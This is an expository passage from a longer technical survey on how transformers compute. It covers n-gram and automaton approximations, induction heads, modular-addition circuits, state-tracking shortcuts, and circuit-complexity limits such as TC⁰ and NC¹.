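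The tables are no longer enough when a model has a second layer, because the heads in that layer compute their attention scores from vectors that the first layer has already changed. If the first layer has 12 heads, each score expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms, most of which depend on where the first layer attended in this particular context. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, some second-layer heads used the first layer's changes to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. These heads, called induction heads, work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so a fixed table of which tokens go together can't describe what they do.

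The expansion doesn't work for feed-forward layers because they replace negative numbers with zero, an operation that doesn't distribute over a sum. For example, applying it to 2 + (−1) gives 1, but applying it to 2 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 2. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the method can account for less than a third of such a network.

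### Approximating a network with n-grams

If an exact rewriting can't be found, an approximation may still be informative. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the largest n-gram model so far, with counts from 5 trillion tokens and no limit on n. To predict the next token, the model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in that text and counts which tokens followed it.

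A table of such counts would be impossibly large, so the program computes them on request. It stores the text and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. For the string "abab", the order is "ab", "abab", "b", "bab", so both occurrences of "ab" are next to each other. The program can count any phrase by finding the first and last entries that begin with it, usually in under 20 milliseconds. For 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes about 10 terabytes, while a table of 5-gram counts alone would take 28.

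This model gave the actual next token in human-written text a probability above one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. It did so over 75% of the time when the matching ending had at least 15 tokens. These results don't measure how closely the model matches a transformer.

Other results in the same study show that the two differ. When Llama-2, a family of transformers from Meta, gave the correct token a very low probability, the n-gram model predicted it more than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues also averaged the n-gram model's predictions with those of GPT-J, a transformer trained on the same text. This lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, from GPT-J's 6.51 to 5.85. Averaging wouldn't have helped if both models had made the same predictions. The n-gram model also sometimes predicts irrelevant tokens, which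 can derail longer generated text.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) directly compared n-gram predictions with a transformer's. The main experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Each n-gram rule takes up to seven recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard, then counts which tokens followed the resulting pattern in the training text. For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and recorded whether both had the same most likely token.

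| Tokens of context | Rules available | Agreement with the best rule | Agreement with a single fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 89 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 378 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The fixed procedure always uses the longest ending of the preceding text that also occurs in the training text, up to the given length. With a different measure of closeness, the best rules reached 79%, and 68% on Wikipedia.

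Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's output, so the high figures don't mean that an n-gram model could replace the transformer on 78% of predictions. Some of the agreement comes from having 378 rules to choose from. Only the table's figures for the fixed procedure describe a model that could make predictions by itself. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't show why a particular rule fits a particular context.

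The rules can still be used to study training. As it went on, the transformer's predictions moved away from those of rules with four or fewer tokens of context, but kept getting closer to those of rules with six or seven. Nguyen also trained the model five times on differently shuffled data. Predictions that were similar in all five runs tended to be close to those of one of the rules, even for rare contexts.

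### Extracting an automaton

An automaton would be more useful than a set of rules chosen afterwards, because it makes its own predictions and standard algorithms can analyse it. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) shows how to extract one from a trained recurrent network. The method uses Dana Angluin's learning algorithm L\*, which queries whether particular strings belong to a language. L\* treats two prefixes as the same state until it finds an ending that completes a string in the language when added to one but not the other. Once it has a complete automaton, it submits the automaton for a check that returns a counterexample if the automaton is wrong.

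We can answer questions about individual strings by running the network on them, but we can't directly confirm this way that a whole automaton is correct. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped the network's possible memory vectors into a finite number of regions and compared the automaton with this coarser version of the network. They report that the method efficiently extracts accurate automata even from networks with large memory vectors. But L\* has to construct every state, so it works only if the language has a small automaton, which rules out, for example, the N-places-back task with N = 100.

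The grouping step relies on the recurrent network's fixed-size memory, which a transformer doesn't have. Agarwal and colleagues try to solve this by first rewriting a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. For the last token in a string, the output of attention is one sum divided by another, and a recurrent network can update both sums as it reads. But every term in these sums contains the last token's query, so the recurrent network has to know the last token before it starts reading, and has to start again when another token arrives. The rewriting therefore doesn't produce a network that reads each token once with a fixed memory.

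The next step is to approximate the recurrent network with a weighted automaton, which adds up the weights of all paths a string can take through its states instead of accepting or rejecting the string. This requires a matrix whose entry in row p and column s is the network's output on the string p followed by s. The rank of the infinite matrix is the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that reproduces the network exactly. Keeping only the strongest patterns in a finite part of the matrix gives an approximate automaton. The finite matrix has 225 entries with two symbols and strings of up to three symbols, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ with GPT-3's vocabulary and strings of up to two tokens.

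### When the match ends with familiar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, and held out some systematically different inputs for testing. They then simplified the networks' internal vectors, for example by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar vectors. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on the held-out ones.

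The simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original network handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the network. When it did better, someone who studied it could credit the network with a more general rule than it had learned. One possible cause of the mismatch is that these methods keep the differences that matter most in the data used to build the simplified version. If that data contains only shallow brackets, a direction that the network uses for deep nesting may look like noise.

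The same problem could affect n-gram approximations. Nguyen measured agreement on new stories from the same collection as the training text, where many short phrases recur. If a sequence of random tokens is repeated, an induction head can find the earlier copy and continue it. N-gram counts from the training text would be almost useless here, because hardly any of the sequence's phrases would have occurred in that text.

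## Do trained transformers work the way the proofs construct them?

In small experiments, some trained transformers work the way the proofs construct them, but the proofs alone give no reason to expect this. An existence proof needs only one set of weights that works, and other sets may work too. For example, Svete and Cotterell build three different transformers for the same n-gram model.

### Three ways to build a trigram model

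If n = 3 and the vocabulary is 0 and 1, the model predicts the next token from the last two, so there are four possible histories, ignoring the padding at the start of a string. After the history 10, for example, the next token might be 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8.

One construction has a single layer with n − 1 heads, here two. At the last position, one head copies the latest token and the other copies the token before it. If the text ends in 10, the heads output (0, 1) for the 1 and (1, 0) for the 0, which are joined into (0, 1, 1, 0). A feed-forward network then has one unit for each possible two-token history. The unit for 10 adds the second and third entries, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it outputs 1. The units for 00, 01 and 11 all output 0.

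The output matrix, the last in the network, stores the trigram table. It has one column per history, and the column for the history 10 contains log 0.2 and log 0.8. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with a single 1 selects one column, and softmax turns the logarithms back into 0.2 and 0.8.

The other two constructions look up the probabilities in the same way but collect the history differently. With n − 1 layers of one head each, every layer copies information forward by one position, so after two layers the last position holds both tokens. With one layer and one head, the head attends to the last two positions together and writes each token at a decimal place that depends on its position, so 10 and 01 give different numbers. A deeper feed-forward network then decodes the result. This last construction needs bits in proportion to the string's length, while logarithmic growth is enough for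 the other two.

Testing the three networks' outputs cannot distinguish them, but removing a head could. Doing so removes one of the two copied tokens in the two-head network and both in the single-head network.

Svete and Cotterell conclude that we can't tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model by looking at individual components, such as the positions a head attends to. They also don't suggest that trained models use any of their constructions. One reason to doubt that they do is the size of the history vector. With GPT-3's vocabulary, a trigram model built this way needs a vector with 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens, whereas GPT-3's own vectors have 12,288. The existence proof is equally valid for all three mechanisms, so we have to look at trained networks to find out which ones training produces.

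### Correct brackets, almost random attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. The textbook method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and some earlier work had found such attention patterns.

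The theory allows many other patterns. Wen and colleagues prove that, under minor conditions, a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket can predict optimally at every length only if the contributions of two matching brackets cancel in the second layer. If each matched pair left a small remainder, inserting the same pair into the string thousands of times would make the remainders add up until, after layer normalisation, they outweighed everything else. The network could then no longer identify which opening bracket was still unmatched.

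Even uniform attention can satisfy this condition. In the string "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, so a sum over all positions contains only "[" at depth 1. The next closing bracket must therefore be "]". If several brackets are still open, each has its own depth, so the sum still shows which one is innermost. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these networks reached more than 99% accuracy.

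Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer networks in the ordinary way, with one head per layer, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. To compare the attention patterns from 40 random initialisations, they summed the squared differences between pairs of patterns on a test string. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, not far below the 2.85 they found for randomly generated patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth.

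Looking at a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can make it approximate either of two quite different transformers, with any one chosen matrix the same in both pruned versions.

These results count against methods that examine one component at a time, but not against tracing information through a whole network. They also don't prove that the 40 networks ran 40 different algorithms. The networks could all have made matching brackets roughly cancel, with other parts of each network compensating for the differences in attention.

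### Counting inside the prompt

A trigram table in the output matrix doesn't help if the right probabilities change from one text to the next. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain with two or three states and random transition probabilities. The network therefore had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

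Counting past transitions is close to the best way to predict the chain's next state. Suppose the chain has k states, the current state has occurred N times before, and state j followed it c of those times. The estimated probability that j comes next is then (c + 1)/(N + k). With three states and seven earlier occurrences, four of them followed by j, the estimate is 5/10. The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero for transitions that haven't occurred yet.

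Two attention layers can do the counting. In the first, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the last position attends equally to every position whose copied token matches the current state. The average of the tokens at those positions gives how often each state came next. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it averages over all earlier occurrences, whereas an ordinary induction head copies from one. They wrote down weights for it, and the two-layer networks they trained learned the same attention pattern. One-layer networks did not learn the task.

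The networks first made uniform predictions, then predicted each state from its overall frequency in the sequence, and only after a long plateau switched abruptly to counting pairs. They learned much faster from chains whose overall frequencies were uninformative, which suggests that learning to use these frequencies delays learning to count pairs.

When the next token depends on the last k tokens, the obvious construction uses k heads in the first layer, one for each token. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, networks with three heads per layer learned to use the last two tokens, while single-headed networks never did better than they could by using one. But in *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) found that with enough training, two-layer networks with one head per layer could learn chains that depend on the last four tokens. Three layers were enough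 for eight tokens, the most they tried. Their networks also had feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which Edelman and colleagues had left out.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that three layers with one head each are enough for any k. A head gives each of the last k tokens a different weight, proportional to a power of two. If the weights are 2, 4 and 8 from the latest token to the oldest, the history 101 adds 10 to the total for token 1 and 4 to the total for token 0, and no other three-bit history gives the same totals. Layer normalisation then scales these vectors of totals to the same length, so that the dot product of two vectors is largest exactly when the histories match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced the number of layers to two.

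So the rule of one head per token came from one construction and doesn't apply to transformers in general. But the new proof doesn't explain the experiments either. Low error shows that the trained networks estimate the probabilities well, but it doesn't show that they use powers of two to do it.

Exact counting also has few examples to work with. With five possible tokens there are 25 histories of length two, so each occurs only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) showed that trained induction heads compensate by also using partial matches. If m of the tokens in an earlier history agree with the present one, the earlier history's weight is proportional to exp(βm), where β is a number set by the attention weights. With β = 2, an exact match of two tokens counts about 55 times as much as no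 match, and a one-token match about 7 times as much, whereas with β = 100 only exact matches matter.

Adding a beginning marker to each sequence changed how the networks computed their predictions. With the marker, the induction head gave a fixed share of its attention to the marker and the rest to exact matches. Attending to the marker in this way has the same effect as adding a constant to every count. Networks with and without the marker both came close to the best possible predictions.

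D'Angelo and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which histories with the same latest token tend to have similar continuations. On this task, the networks used partial matches even with the marker. A hand-built network with only two adjustable numbers predicted about as well as fully trained ones, and a standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, showed the same attention pattern. In this case, training does produce the mechanism constructed in the proof. One likely reason is that D'Angelo and colleagues designed their construction to explain how trained networks handle scarce data, whereas Svete and Cotterell only needed to show that a solution exists.

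Computing these estimates doesn't require an attention mechanism. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), for Markov chains, a single layer of Mamba, a recurrent design, can also compute counts with a constant added.

### How the number of chains selects the circuit

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. If the training sequences come from a fixed set of chains instead, the network can also solve the task by storing every chain's transition probabilities in its weights and using the prompt only to identify the chain. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that learning from the prompt is best understood as a mixture of different algorithms, not as one ability.

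Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the circuits behind these algorithms in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026). They trained two-layer transformers on chains with ten states and varied the number of chains in the training set.

| Chains in the training set | What the network learns after it has learned overall frequencies |
|---|---|
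| Fewer than about 94 | To recognise the chain and recall its stored probabilities |
| About 94 to 7,000 | A statistical induction head, then, with more training, to recognise and recall |
| More than about 7,000 | A statistical induction head, which it keeps |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because near it the switch to memorisation takes too long to observe.

The circuit that recognises chains works differently from an induction head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The last feed-forward layer combines the average with the current state and produces the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the average from a sequence generated by chain B and inserting it while the network was reading a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted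 according to chain B.

Here the weights hold transition tables, as in the trigram construction, but there are many of them, and the model uses the prompt to select one. This works with shorter prompts than counting does, because recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. It fails on chains that weren't in the training set.

Close to the lower threshold, chance determines whether and when a network forms an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed the head early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

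The threshold also depends on how fast each circuit forms. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the current chain. Slowing the learning left the architecture unchanged, so the network could represent the same functions as before, and no expressivity theorem could have predicted the resulting shift.

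Gibson and colleagues found that the averaging circuit can also learn to predict unfamiliar chains almost optimally, without relying on memorisation. They tested it in a stripped-down network that couldn't form an induction head, and it succeeded as long as it trained on enough chains and the averaged vector had about 100 entries or more. A chain with ten states has 100 transition probabilities, so a vector of this size has room for all of them. Good predictions on new chains are therefore not enough to show that a network uses an induction head.

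### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is the best-known example of a task with several learned algorithms. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Storing the answers to all 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems would take about 87,000 bits, so the counting argument that rules out a full lookup table for GPT-3 doesn't rule one out for this transformer.

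The training set contained 30% of the problems. The network memorised these within about 1,400 passes through the data but still failed on the rest, and it solved nearly all of the rest only after about 14,000 passes. Memorised answers cover only the training problems, so the final network must solve the others in a different way.

Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on circles. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network computes the cosine of the combined angle from the identity

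cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

and the sine from a similar one. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 instead of 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

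Removing any of these five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions worse, while removing all the others did not. This is evidence that the network does not look up answers in a table. If it gave the correct answer a high score and every other answer the same low score, all 56 possible frequencies would contribute equally.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks add on a circle in a different way. They called the method above the Clock and this one the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of the points at angles wa and wb lies on the line through the centre of the circle at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The feed-forward layer can work out the answer from this line.

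In the Pizza method, the average can lie close to the centre, where it provides almost no information about the sum. With modulus 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, and k = 1, two numbers that differ by 29 have an average only 0.03 from the centre. Adding a circle with k = 2 solves this problem, because the average of the same pair is 0.999 from the centre of that circle. A Pizza network therefore assigns a higher probability to its answer for some pairs of numbers than for others, even if it gets every sum right. The Clock's scores depend only on the sum, so the two methods can agree on every answer while giving different probabilities.

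Zhong and colleagues found that a network's architecture affects which method it learns. Networks with uniform attention, which already computes an average, learned the Pizza, while networks with ordinary attention could learn the Clock. Gradual changes in attention strength or network width led to abrupt switches between the two. Some networks combined several imperfect methods.

McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, question whether these are different algorithms. They argue that all these networks carry out the same abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the correct answer is the one the groups have in common. Both descriptions can be right, because two networks can follow the same abstract procedure and still differ in whether they multiply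 or average. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm is therefore clear only if it specifies which intermediate steps must match.

### Tracking a state without stepping through it

A finite automaton takes 100 steps to process 100 symbols. A transformer processes all the symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a transformer can still compute the automaton's states.

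The construction treats each symbol as a function from states to states. In the automaton that checks whether the number of 1s is odd, a 0 keeps the state and a 1 swaps it. For the string 11010111, combining neighbouring symbols in pairs gives keep, swap, swap, keep. Combining these results in pairs gives swap, swap, and combining those gives keep. The automaton therefore finishes in the state where it started, which is correct for six 1s. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and 100 symbols would take seven rounds. If each layer carries out one round, the required depth grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

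This works for every finite automaton. For many automata, Liu, Ash and colleagues also found shortcuts whose depth doesn't depend on the input's length. For example, a network can find the parity of the 1s by counting them all at once and checking whether the total is odd.

General constructions can use more layers than a particular function needs, though. Svete and Cotterell calculate that applying the fixed-depth construction to an n-gram model would take (Tⁿ⁻¹)²(n − 1) log T layers. For the binary trigram model, this is 32 layers with logarithms to base 2, while their own one-head version uses two. The depth in a proof may reflect how general the proof is rather than how difficult the function is.

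The shortcuts differ from the automaton in their intermediate steps. If we change the automaton's state after the fifth symbol, every later state may change too. In the pairwise method, the result for the last position doesn't use the state after the fifth symbol, so changing that state where the network outputs it doesn't affect the last result.

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols, and found that shallow networks could learn to predict the states accurately. A network with 16 or fewer layers can't use a separate layer to update the state for each of 100 symbols, so it must use some shortcut. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which one.

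*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internal computation of language models trained to read a series of instructions for rearranging three or five items and give the resulting order. The models consistently learned one of two methods. Some combined the permutations in a way that closely resembled the pairwise construction, with deeper layers combining longer stretches. Others first computed whether the permutations so far amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which for five items reduces the possible orders from 120 to 60. They then used a version of the pairwise method to choose among the remaining orders.

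Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the two methods by transplanting internal vectors between inputs and by testing whether simple classifiers could read the even-or-odd feature from the early layers. They could also steer a model towards either method by first training it on a task that encouraged or discouraged using this feature.

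## What do theorems about limits and universality rule in or out?

The models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained combine permutations in pairs, which takes more layers as the list of permutations grows. A containment theorem can settle whether other weights could handle lists of any length with a fixed number of layers, because it covers every setting of the weights. Experiments test only some settings, so another network might still do better.

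We can learn more about a trained network's mechanism from containment theorems than from existence theorems. If the network meets a containment theorem's assumptions, the theorem rules out every mechanism that would compute a function outside the specified class. Many mechanisms usually remain, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the network uses.

### Three classes of circuits

Theorists usually state these limits in terms of Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Every circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a language needs a separate circuit for each input length n. A circuit class limits how fast size and depth may grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits suit transformers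 better than grammars and automata do, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

*Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) and *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) give the standard definitions of the three classes that matter most here:

- AC⁰: the depth stays constant as n grows, the size is at most polynomial in n, and the gates are AND, OR and NOT. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
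- TC⁰: the same, but with majority gates too, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹: each gate has at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n.

Parity shows how these circuit classes differ. The formula for the parity of three bits had four terms, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s. For n bits, such a formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. Deeper AC⁰ circuits need fewer gates, but at any constant depth the number still grows faster than every polynomial. A TC⁰ circuit can instead count the 1s. For each k, one gate tests whether at least k of the bits are 1, which a majority gate can do if we add enough constant inputs. The parity is 1 if, for some odd k, at least k bits are 1 but fewer than k + 1 are. This takes the same few layers of gates for every n. An NC¹ circuit can combine the bits in pairs, because the number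 of rounds grows only with log n.

Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, because majority is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. Most theorists expect TC⁰ to be strictly smaller than NC¹, but no one has proved it.

### What one forward pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer lies within TC⁰ if the number of bits in each of its numbers grows with log n, where n is the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites this as one of the tighter known bounds. The argument, in outline, assumes a network of fixed width, so the vector at one position takes up c · log₂ n bits for some constant c. Any function of that many bits has a table with n^c rows, and a circuit of constant depth can look up a row. This covers the feed-forward part and, with a larger c, the attention score for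 a pair of positions. Only the weighted sum in attention involves all positions, and threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore needs only constant depth, as does any fixed number of layers.

The circuit in this argument has one stage per layer, and the bits that pass between stages encode the network's own vectors. So it preserves the network's states between layers but replaces the steps inside each layer with tables. It doesn't show what the vectors represent.

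Hard attention that copies from a single position gives a smaller class. The head only has to find a position that no other position outscores, and an AND gate over the comparisons can test this without counting. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) cites 2022 proofs that transformers with this kind of attention lie within AC⁰, and that those whose heads average over all the top-scoring positions lie within TC⁰. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that softmax transformers also fall into AC⁰ if each number has a constant number of bits, because rounding then stops them from counting beyond a threshold.

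Theorists know exactly which languages two idealised kinds of transformer without position information recognise. Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that masked hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Li and Cotterell proved in 2025 that masked softmax transformers with fixed precision recognise exactly the languages defined by temporal-logic formulas whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position".

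| Idealised transformer, one forward pass | Class that contains its functions | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to one position | AC⁰ | No |
| The same, masked, without position information | Star-free languages | Yes |
| Softmax, constant number of bits | AC⁰ | No |
| The same, masked, without position information | Formulas with only "at some earlier position" | Yes |
| Average-hard attention | TC⁰ | No |
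| Softmax, number of bits grows with log n | TC⁰ | No |

The language (ab)\* separates the two exact classes. An automaton for it alternates between a state where the next symbol must be a and one where it must be b, so it keeps returning to states it has left. The automata that match Li and Cotterell's transformers can't return to a state they have left, so these transformers can't recognise (ab)\*. Masked hard-attention transformers can, because a head can select the position just before the current one.

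A containment result can correct a mistaken conclusion from tests. Masked hard-attention networks without position information recognize only star-free languages, and parity isn't star-free. If such a network gives the right parity for every string of up to 50 bits, it must still fail on some longer string. It therefore isn't keeping a running parity that would work at every length, even if the tests suggest it is. The theorem doesn't identify the method the network uses instead.

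### Composing five permutations, or five million

Suppose five balls lie in places 1 to 5, and each instruction in a list permutes them. The task is to find where the balls end up. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can solve this. A circuit can also combine the instructions in pairs, which puts the problem in NC¹.

Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is complete for NC¹, so a very simple translation turns every problem in NC¹ into a list of permutations of five objects. His proof shows how permutations can carry out logic. It uses a permutation α that moves the object in place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and a permutation β that moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. It applies α, then β, then the reverse of α, then the reverse of β.

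| Start | After α | After β | After reversing α | After reversing β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Every ball ends up in a new place. We can let a bit x control α and its reverse, so that we skip both if x is 0, and let y control β and its reverse in the same way. If x is 0, only β and its reverse remain, and they cancel, as α and its reverse do if y is 0. So the balls move exactly when x AND y is 1.

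The result is again a permutation that moves all five balls in one cycle, so we can nest the trick by replacing each of the four instructions with a list of instructions that computes another AND. NOT needs no extra instructions, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ instructions. If d grows with log n, the list's length is polynomial in n. With four or fewer balls, nesting the trick eventually leaves every ball where it started, and a TC⁰ circuit can compose permutations of that many balls.

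A transformer covered by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem can therefore correctly compose every list of permutations of five objects, however long, in one forward pass only if TC⁰ = NC¹. If the classes differ, any such transformer gives a wrong answer for some list, whatever mechanism it uses.

The conclusion applies only when lists can grow without limit, though. If a list has at most K instructions, there are finitely many inputs, so a large enough constant-depth circuit can store all the answers. Membership in TC⁰ depends only on how circuit size grows with n, so the argument doesn't give a length at which a network with a given number of layers must fail.

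That length may be very large. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) constructs a softmax transformer for any finite automaton and any maximum length, with depth and width that grow only with the logarithm of that length. Combining a million instructions pairwise takes 20 rounds. If each round took four layers, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could run 24 rounds, enough for almost 17 million instructions. The conjectured limit is therefore consistent with trained models successfully tracking five items on the lengths tested.

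### Is the separation still unproved?

*TC0 wires*, a page from a catalogue of open problems, listed TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as open on 10 August 2026. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, from October 2026, still assumes that TC⁰ doesn't contain NL, the class of problems a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. A proof of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have made that assumption unnecessary, because NL contains NC¹. The limit on permutation composition therefore remains conditional.

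The proven lower bounds for threshold circuits are far weaker than the conjecture. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires to compute the parity of n inputs, where c is about 2.41. At depth 10 with a million inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is 0.2% more than one wire per input. According to *TC0 wires*, Chen and Tell proved that a bound of the same form for an NC¹-complete problem, if it held for every c above 1, would separate TC⁰ from NC¹. With c = 1.1, the same calculation gives about 200 wires per input.

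One obstacle is the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs use an efficiently testable property that distinguishes hard functions from easy ones. But TC⁰ circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe no efficient test can tell from random ones. If they are right, no proof of this kind can show that a problem needs threshold circuits of more than polynomial size.

AI systems have recently made progress on related problems. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved a 40-year-old bound for AC⁰ circuits with three layers of gates. In a November paper, an OpenAI model may also have proved the first bound for general circuits that grows faster than the number of inputs, but independent specialists have yet to confirm it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. That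 bound is for checking whether a list contains duplicates. An AC⁰ circuit can do this by comparing every pair of entries at once, so the bound can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

### A hypothesis that failed

A different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), has been disproved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n true-or-false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the values. Under ETH, there is a fixed δ above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(δn) in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved this, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). For large enough n, this beats 2^(δn) for every fixed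 δ, but the gain comes slowly because √log n is still only about 3.7 at a million variables.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is then false too. SETH says that for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n) (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022). OpenAI's algorithm works for conditions of any fixed width, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. So for every k, it runs in less than 2^(n/2) time once n is large enough, which contradicts SETH with ε = ½.

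This removes the support for some well-known results on how much time attention takes to compute. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Alman and Song showed that an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time if the entries of the query and key matrices are small enough, but that with somewhat larger entries, no algorithm can do much better than quadratic time if SETH holds. The theorem is still valid, but with a false premise it no longer gives any reason to think that attention needs quadratic time. This doesn't mean that a faster algorithm exists.

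Some of these lower bounds may need only a weaker assumption than SETH, the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, finding two perpendicular vectors among n vectors takes nearly quadratic time when their dimension grows faster than log n. SETH implies this hypothesis but not the other way round, so any lower bound that needs only the hypothesis could still hold if SETH is false.

These results concern how quickly a computer can calculate attention, not which functions transformers can express. None of the containment theorems in the table depends on ETH or SETH. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't by itself put NC¹ problems into constant-depth threshold circuits, so it doesn't make the conjecture behind the permutation argument less plausible.

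### From one pass to a chain of thought

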